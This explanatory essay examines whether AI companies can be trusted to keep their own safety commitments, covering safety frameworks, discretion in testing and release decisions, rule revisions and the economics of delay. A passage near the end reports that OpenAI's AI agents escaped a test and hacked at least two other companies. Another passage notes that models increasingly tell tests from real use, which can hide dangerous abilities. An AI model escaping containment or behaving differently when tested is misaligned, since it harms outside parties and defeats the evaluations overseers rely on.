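# Can AI companies be trusted to carry out their own safety commitments?

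## What have AI companies promised, and what remains to be decided?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies about how they will test, protect, disclose or hold back their AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers of advanced AI have made such promises since 2023. In most cases the company that makes a promise also writes the detailed rules, applies them and judges whether it has complied. This is called self-governance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

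The promises matter most at a release decision, when a company chooses whether to launch, delay, restrict or cancel a model or product. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even where its written policy did not require it. The discretion that written rules leave to a company can therefore make it more or less careful than those rules require.

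### Three layers of promises

The oldest commitments date from 2023, when the Biden administration agreed on eight promises with AI companies. Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They promised to have testers inside and outside the company attack their models ("red-teaming"), share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

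Under one clause, promises that mention particular models cover only those that are "overall more powerful" than the signatory's current most advanced model. A small model that is unusually capable in virology could therefore fall outside the scope. Each company makes the comparison itself.

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories agreed to publish protocols explaining how they will test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The pledge was thus largely a commitment to make more detailed commitments later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published such protocols.

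The third layer consists of safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, setting out what the company will test for and what it will do at each level of danger. Its core is a set of if-then rules. If capability or risk reaches a specified level, called a threshold, the framework requires a stated response. This is usually a safeguard, meaning a measure that lowers risk, such as filtering requests, limiting access or protecting a model from theft.

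OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold when it introduces a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

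METR found nine recurring parts in twelve AI companies' safety frameworks: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards at release, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a procedure for updates. All twelve companies describe safeguards, accountability and updates, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state when they would stop developing a model.

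AI companies often revise their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version that year, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025 and has since added a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework itself. According to METR's December 2025 survey, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks, while xAI relied more than most companies on numerical test scores.

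Some of these revisions changed the central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

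When companies release a new model, they commonly publish a system card (or model card), a report on the model's tests and risks. Outsiders rely heavily on this report to see how a company has applied its framework.

### One promise, followed to launch

One common type of promise is "We will test again when an update materially improves performance." Suppose a company's engineers finish an update that makes a model already on the market better at writing code, and the update launches in two weeks. Before then, someone at the company has to settle at least eight questions that the promise leaves open.

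| Choice left open | What a careful answer costs the company | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a material improvement | Full tests for many updates that turn out to be harmless | Anyone against whom a user could turn a new ability |
| Which version to test | A special copy of the model, and repeat tests if the model changes again | People exposed to users who get round the safeguards |
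| Which tests to run | Experts' time, laboratory studies, computing power | Possible victims of rare but severe misuse, most of whom are not customers |
| How long testing may take | Lost sales and perhaps a lead over a rival | The public, and the company itself if testing spares it a recall |
| What result is worrying | New safeguards, refusals that annoy customers, a narrower launch | The public; a bar set too low helps nobody and deprives users of a useful product |
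| Who learns the result | A risk of leaks and awkward questions | Staff who might spot a mistake, and governments that need time to prepare |
| Who can delay the launch | Some of management's control over its own timetable | The public, when safety and commercial judgement conflict |
| What to publish | Trade secrets, reputation, possibly hints for attackers | Customers, outside researchers and other developers |

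Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs one only if it shows "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risks. The second condition is new. In version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes, a material increase was enough by itself. The change is sensible in some cases, since a model that has become much better at translating poetry hardly needs a new test for weapons expertise. But the company now has to judge the danger before it runs the assessment designed to measure it, using at most the results of lighter tests that it "may" conduct.

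A company can instead define "material" with a number. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, a comprehensive assessment was due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of a model's training, or after six months of accumulated refinements. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily than a term like "material", but the number is only a proxy, and an update might acquire one dangerous skill while staying well below a fourfold increase. Anthropic's current policy uses a qualitative test. It promises a new published analysis between regular reports when the company releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

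Whoever decides that an update is not material in effect settles the other seven matters too, because no new test takes place and there is no result to report. Outsiders may never learn that anyone made a decision.

The version of a model that customers receive has usually learned to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI therefore promises to test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. OpenAI also runs slower "deep dives", which may involve human experts or laboratory studies, when the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, asks for them. The automated tests have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous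 ability could go unnoticed before release.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The policy required tests every three months. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests and the delay posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But Anthropic set the deadline, judged its own failure to meet it, and then extended it, and the same procedure would have applied to a serious delay.

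Once the results are in, someone has to decide whether they are bad. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance but weighs all the evidence to make the final decision. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold and the company finds the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include moving the threshold. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there was no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is.

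Companies do not always use their discretion at this step to favour a launch. OpenAI had room to give itself the benefit of the doubt about its model Astra, but did not. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September, after further tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

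Companies differ in who can delay a launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", though the board may reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's safety policy, make the final decision on the company's risk assessments and then inform the board. Google DeepMind gives the task to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

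Largely the same people decide what information the company releases. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and the company judges whether both conditions hold. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for release for major launches, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and notes each redaction in the public version. But those reports appear every three to six months, so an outsider would have to rely on a system card for the update in the example, if the company issued one.

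There are legitimate reasons for this latitude. Google DeepMind points out that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its judgements will often be partly subjective. A rule that fixed all eight answers in advance would sometimes require weeks of testing for a trivial update, and it would become outdated once models developed unforeseen abilities. The company's own engineers also know the model better than anyone else. These are good reasons for someone to have discretion, but whether it should be the company is a separate matter. That depends on three questions that recur at almost every step towards launch.

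The people who run the tests see the results first, and the company then largely decides how much to share with its other staff, its board, governments and the public.

A company has to decide when to involve its safety staff, the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of its systems. If they first see an update a few days before launch, they have time for little more than the quick tests. If they join when the engineers are planning the update, they can influence which version to test and how much time to set aside for testing.

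The public has a stake in how AI companies weigh safety against other goals, but the people who make these judgements work for the companies. Anthropic has promised to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

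## How much do the written rules leave to the company's judgement?

AI companies interpret the rules in their own safety frameworks, make the final decision in each case, and can rewrite the rules. Clearer wording would leave less room for interpretation, but it would not stop a chief executive from accepting a risk against the advice of safety staff, or the company from adopting a vaguer rule the following year.

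### Interpreting the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them by importance. The criteria cover four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which here means who decides and who checks. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Saying the company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

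The total scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 of Abu Dhabi (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. A company that adopted the best provision of any of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could write much firmer rules by copying their peers. They have most to copy in governance, where the median was 20% and the best provisions together would score 75%. In risk analysis the best provisions would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI.

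Vague wording is one reason for the low scores. Most of the companies qualify important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept in terms outsiders could verify, since they tend to rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable". Google DeepMind wrote that it may update its safety arguments "if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Such wording helps explain why it finished just behind Meta. AI Lab Watch, a ranking that counts evidence beyond the frameworks, put Google DeepMind ahead, with 20% to Meta's 5%.

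Several companies also measure risk against what their competitors offer. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. If a rival released a model with that ability, the threshold would not apply to Meta's next model, even though a second such model could give more people that ability. Meta's rule would then be laxer, though its wording had not changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for every company that measures against it.

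There is also a case for relative standards. Withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has noted that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The SaferAI scores rate companies' documents and are weak evidence of how the companies behave. A company scores well for detailed promises even if it breaks them, and gets no credit for strict internal procedures that its public policy leaves out. The researchers also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for defining a threshold that was too high to be useful. The 18% figure doesn't measure discretion either, because a framework loses marks for omitting a subject as well as for treating it vaguely.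 The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it first place. The quotations are better evidence than the total scores because anyone can check whether a company used a word like "may".

Even a rule with a number in it can leave much to the company's judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. To apply this test, Anthropic has to choose a measure of progress, estimate how fast progress would otherwise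 have been, and separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

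In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

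On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

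Anthropic used its discretion here to declare that a threshold had been met based on a forecast, before it had seen the effect in its current models. The same wording would probably have allowed it to wait longer. Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable". Anthropic must then get an outside review of any risk report that it has significantly redacted, and some of its promises to delay development can take effect.

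### Who makes the final decision

After interpreting its rules, a company still has to decide what to do. The three companies divide this task as follows.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff who draft and criticise the risk report, and usually some outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Normally nobody. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve |
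| Google DeepMind | No named body | "The appropriate governance function" | No named body |

OpenAI has the most clearly defined advisers. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group but only 50% for that group's ability to challenge management, because the company's leaders can decide without it. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", which are the risks that remain after safeguards are in place.

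Anthropic comes closest to giving a safety official a veto. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, and the policy requires the officer and the chief executive to make the final decision together. It has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", proposes changes to the policy, and receives reports of possible violations, although a complaint about the officer can go to a board member.

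Concentrating these duties in one officer has advantages, because the officer knows the rules well and staff know whom to ask. But industries with a longer history of managing serious risks often separate the people who take a risk from the people who challenge it. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for creating the post, by far the highest score on that criterion, but could not tell from the policy which of these two groups the officer belongs to.

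Google DeepMind has become less specific about who reviews its decisions. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it named three internal councils that might do so. In version 3.0 it replaced them with the "appropriate governance function", and the phrase remains in the current version. Companies reorganise often, so a general phrase may save Google DeepMind from correcting the document each time, but outsiders no longer know who is responsible for a decision.

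Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but most lack anyone with the independence to object. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit, in which staff outside the responsible team check whether that team has followed the rules. A board or trust's influence depends on its members, its information and its willingness to overrule management, which a table of formal powers cannot show.

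### Rewriting the rules

The power to rewrite a rule is the broadest of the three, because a company can remove a rule just before having to follow it. The best-known example is the third version of Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the original promise to hold back dangerous models until the company had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise in its general form.

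The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry is widest for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including a group backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that this would require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

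Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs.

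Neither promise to delay would apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. Anthropic also gives this situation as its reason for changing the policy. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its promises do not cover. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November suggests that the company meant this seriously. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the steps Anthropic had taken by then as voluntary and unilateral, and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can reverse them on its own.

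The new policy does guard against casual use of the argument about competitors. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created outside its board, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also explain in the report how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

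Anthropic's promise to pause was already conditional before version 3.0 of its policy. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from version 2.2 under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Yet Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". When version 3.0 made the exception central to the policy in February 2026, it weakened the promise, but by less than it seemed to people who had understood the pause as unconditional.

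OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind introduced a looser provision in version 3.0 of its framework, which allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors already pose.

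OpenAI's conditions are more demanding, and the duty to announce a change would at least alert outsiders. Their weakness is that they compare a company's safeguards with those of a single developer. If that is the least careful developer, a company can relax its safeguards a long way and still be the more protective of the two. A third company could then compare its own safeguards with both.

Anthropic has also separated its voluntary policy from its legal obligations. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what would count as a violation is unclear. Anthropic says in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that it covers the definitions and thresholds in such laws in separate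 compliance documents.

The division is practical, because a statute may define catastrophic risk by specific amounts of harm, while Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the most extreme dangers. But it probably also means that the company risks a fine mainly over the compliance document and remains free to revise the better-known policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. GovAI describes voluntary policies of this kind as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

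### The case for changing the rules

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks before the dangerous abilities they covered existed, so many of the rules were guesses. In 2023, Anthropic set a threshold that would automatically trigger stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. It wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. A year later it concluded that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. In the same revision it dropped fixed figures for how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, because new research can make such figures obsolete.

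An outdated rule can do harm. Staff who spend weeks on a pointless test have less time for useful ones, as Anthropic found when it tried to run full tests every three months. Unnecessary safeguards can block legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions resemble an attacker's.

Rigid rules can also distort risk assessment, an argument that Stelling and colleagues report from the debate over version 3.0. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the whole company, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model falls just short. A company that faces milder consequences may be more willing to admit the danger. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, which fits this prediction, though a single case is weak evidence.

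Anthropic's main argument is that a company that stops development while its competitors continue may not make the public any safer. If it falls behind, it may also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence on the industry and on legislation. A promise is a bad one if keeping it would make the world more dangerous, and withdrawing it in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. The old promise may also have been impossible to keep in some circumstances, because one company cannot be sure of defending its models against the best-resourced state attackers.

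This is a serious argument, and it would justify some unpopular decisions. But it depends on three claims that each company judges for itself: that it is more careful than its rivals, that they would continue without it, and that they would not follow its example. Amodei gives a reason to doubt the last claim. He writes that other companies often adopt Anthropic's responsible practices because job candidates mention those practices when they choose Anthropic over a competitor. If so, rivals might copy a pause too. Amodei could reply that a practice that helps with recruitment is much easier to copy than a halt in development. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which weakens the case for staying in front.

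### Learning or weakening?

When a company replaces a strict safety rule with a more flexible one and says that experience taught it to, outsiders can't always tell whether it learned something or became unwilling to keep the strict rule.

Some revisions come with no explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but the August version left this out. xAI also changed a statement that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" to one that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, and it replaced this with a reference to "historical rates". Either company may have kept or even improved its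 internal practice, but Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot tell without a record of each change and the reason for it.

Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, with marked-up copies that show the changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what has changed since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore check whether the stated reason for a revision fits it. Anthropic's reason for abandoning quarterly tests came from a year of trying to run them, but it abandoned its general promise to pause because of a prediction about competitors. It wrote that a harmful race had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The prediction may be right, but Anthropic did not learn it from testing its models, so the defence that early rules were guesses about danger does not apply to this change.

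In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that helps to create new biological or chemical weapons, making it harder to reach in one way and easier in another. The threshold used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team, but now the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The old threshold also concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that could do about the same amount. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary would learn that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

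Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, four months before declaring that it had been met. The company specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress was steady or slowing. It explained that the threshold should catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might simply continue. This reasoning is coherent, but the change narrowed the threshold as Anthropic was approaching it. If the company was trying to escape the rule, it failed, because it later found that it had met the narrower version too.

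Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap makes it easier to compare promises with results. It lists public goals that the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the original wording to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic says it reached the goal on 6 October 2026. Readers can see from the archive that Anthropic did not quietly lower the target, but Anthropic itself compared its performance with that of the programme's participants and graded the result.

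The timing of a revision often reveals more than the company's explanation for it. A company has less to gain from relaxing a rule long before any model approaches its limit than from relaxing it shortly before a launch. Stelling and colleagues consider unexplained changes most worrying when they come close to an important release decision. Outsiders can usually find the exact date of a revision, but they seldom know which models the company was testing at the time or what the tests had shown.

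## Why might a well-meaning company still choose differently from the public?

A company decides when to launch an AI model, but it suffers only part of the harm if the launch goes badly. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the patients and the hospital. Economists call this an external cost, meaning harm that a decision does to people who didn't make it. Pollution is the textbook case. The owners of a riverside factory may be decent people, but they pay the full price of a filter and suffer little from dirty water downstream, so they tend to buy too few filters.

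### What a delay is worth, and to whom

Suppose a company could delay a launch by four weeks to run more tests and strengthen its safeguards. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The delay would cost the company $200 million in lost sales. It would cost the public another $100 million in lost benefits, because people who would have used the model would have to wait. But it would also cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which would save $500 million on average (0.5% of $100 billion).

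For the public as a whole, including the company's owners, the delay costs $300 million and saves $500 million, so it is worthwhile. For the company alone, the delay costs $200 million. If the company would bear 10% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, waiting saves it only $50 million, so it launches. It prefers to wait only if it would bear more than 40% of the harm, because its share of the $500 million would then exceed $200 million.

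Nobody in this example is greedy or dishonest. Conscience can even have the same effect as a lawsuit, because a chief executive who cares as much about a stranger's loss as a shareholder's will act as if the company bore all of the harm. But a company whose leaders care somewhat about strangers but more about their own staff and investors could still fall well short of 40%.

A company can also be too careful if it pays for every accident but earns only part of the benefit from its product. If the delay saved only $250 million and the company would otherwise bear all of that harm, it would wait, because it would lose only $200 million by waiting. But users would lose another $100 million, which the company ignores, so the public as a whole would lose $300 million to save $250 million.

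The comparison also depends on the delay cutting the risk by half a percentage point, a figure that somebody has to estimate in practice. In this example, the delay is worthwhile for the public if it cuts the risk by more than 0.3 points. An executive who estimates 0.2 points will launch, sincerely believing that the public would agree. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, and the people making the estimate usually know which answer would keep the launch on schedule.

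### When a rival launches anyway

Suppose that a rival has a similar model and will launch it on time whatever the company does. Many attackers could use the rival's model instead, so the company's delay prevents only a third as much harm, and the saving falls to about $167 million.

| Whose interests count | Cost of delay | Saving with no rival | Saving if a rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that bears 10% of the harm | $200 million | $50 million: launch | $17 million: launch |
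| A company that bears 50% | $200 million | $250 million: wait | $83 million: launch |
| A company that bears all of it | $200 million | $500 million: wait | $167 million: launch |
| The public as a whole | $300 million | $500 million: wait | $167 million: launch |

With the rival in the market, waiting alone is no longer worthwhile, even for the public. Making the company responsible for more of the harm wouldn't give it a financial reason to wait, because even if it bore all of the harm, waiting would cost it $200 million and save it $167 million.

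This is the best argument a careful company has for keeping up with careless ones, but it is easy to overstate. The $300 million includes every dollar the company loses, even if someone else gains it. Suppose $160 million of the lost sales go to the rival. The rival's owners are members of the public too, so the delay costs the public at most $140 million, and waiting alone is worthwhile for the public again. The company would still lose $200 million to save itself $17 million. When a company says it would be pointless to wait alone, it may be counting its own loss of market share as everybody's loss. It could fairly answer that the rival's safeguards might be worse, in which case waiting alone and sending customers there would prevent less than a third of the harm.

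If both companies waited, neither would lose customers to the other, so each would lose only the remaining $40 million. Suppose each would bear 10% of any disaster, whichever of them caused it. A joint delay would then save each company $50 million, so both would be better off. But each would do better still by launching while the other waited, because it would gain the other's customers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading AI companies in July.

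The companies' leaders made much the same argument throughout 2026. In a June post quoted by Dawn, Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

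In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. According to a count reproduced by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. The statement therefore shows what many senior people think, but is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

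On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei divided his plan by who could carry it out. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but limits on the speed of progress would require the whole industry, and international limits would require governments. He also wrote that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

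These leaders have an interest in concluding that no company can slow down alone, since it excuses them for carrying on. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the regulated companies. Both companies have at times slowed down alone. Altman said that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test in July and hacked at least two other companies, and Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November. So a company can slow down alone for a while, but its disadvantage grows the longer its rivals carry on.

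Even a sincere company can make promises only about its own conduct, so the natural remedy is an agreement between rivals, but the law may make one difficult. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies may avoid even beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests, for fear of investigation under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Agreeing to delay a release would probably carry more legal risk, because it would keep a product off the market. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

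### Pressure from investors and launch dates

Leaders with a strong conscience could make up for the low share of harm that their company bears, if they were free to act on it. The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an audio version of an essay by Hermle and Leicht, explains why they might not be. Developing the most advanced models takes enormous sums, which only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, other big investors can provide. Those backers have to justify the spending. If they came to believe that a developer might withhold an expensive model for reasons beyond its legal liability, they could fund a less cautious developer instead. A developer must therefore act like a profit-maximising company or lose its place among the leading developers.

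Hermle and Leicht conclude that safety policies last only as long as they are convenient. Their argument applies even when everyone at the company means well. Employees with salaries, shares and careers at stake may decide not to confront management, even if nobody has asked them not to.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He put safety ahead of a very large fundraising opportunity, which someone who cared only about profit would have been less likely to do. But his reason implies that he expected public shareholders to make the work harder. Anthropic kept preparing its own share sale. Karpf, a critic of the industry, took this as a sign that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest were not aligned (*Okay,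 But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

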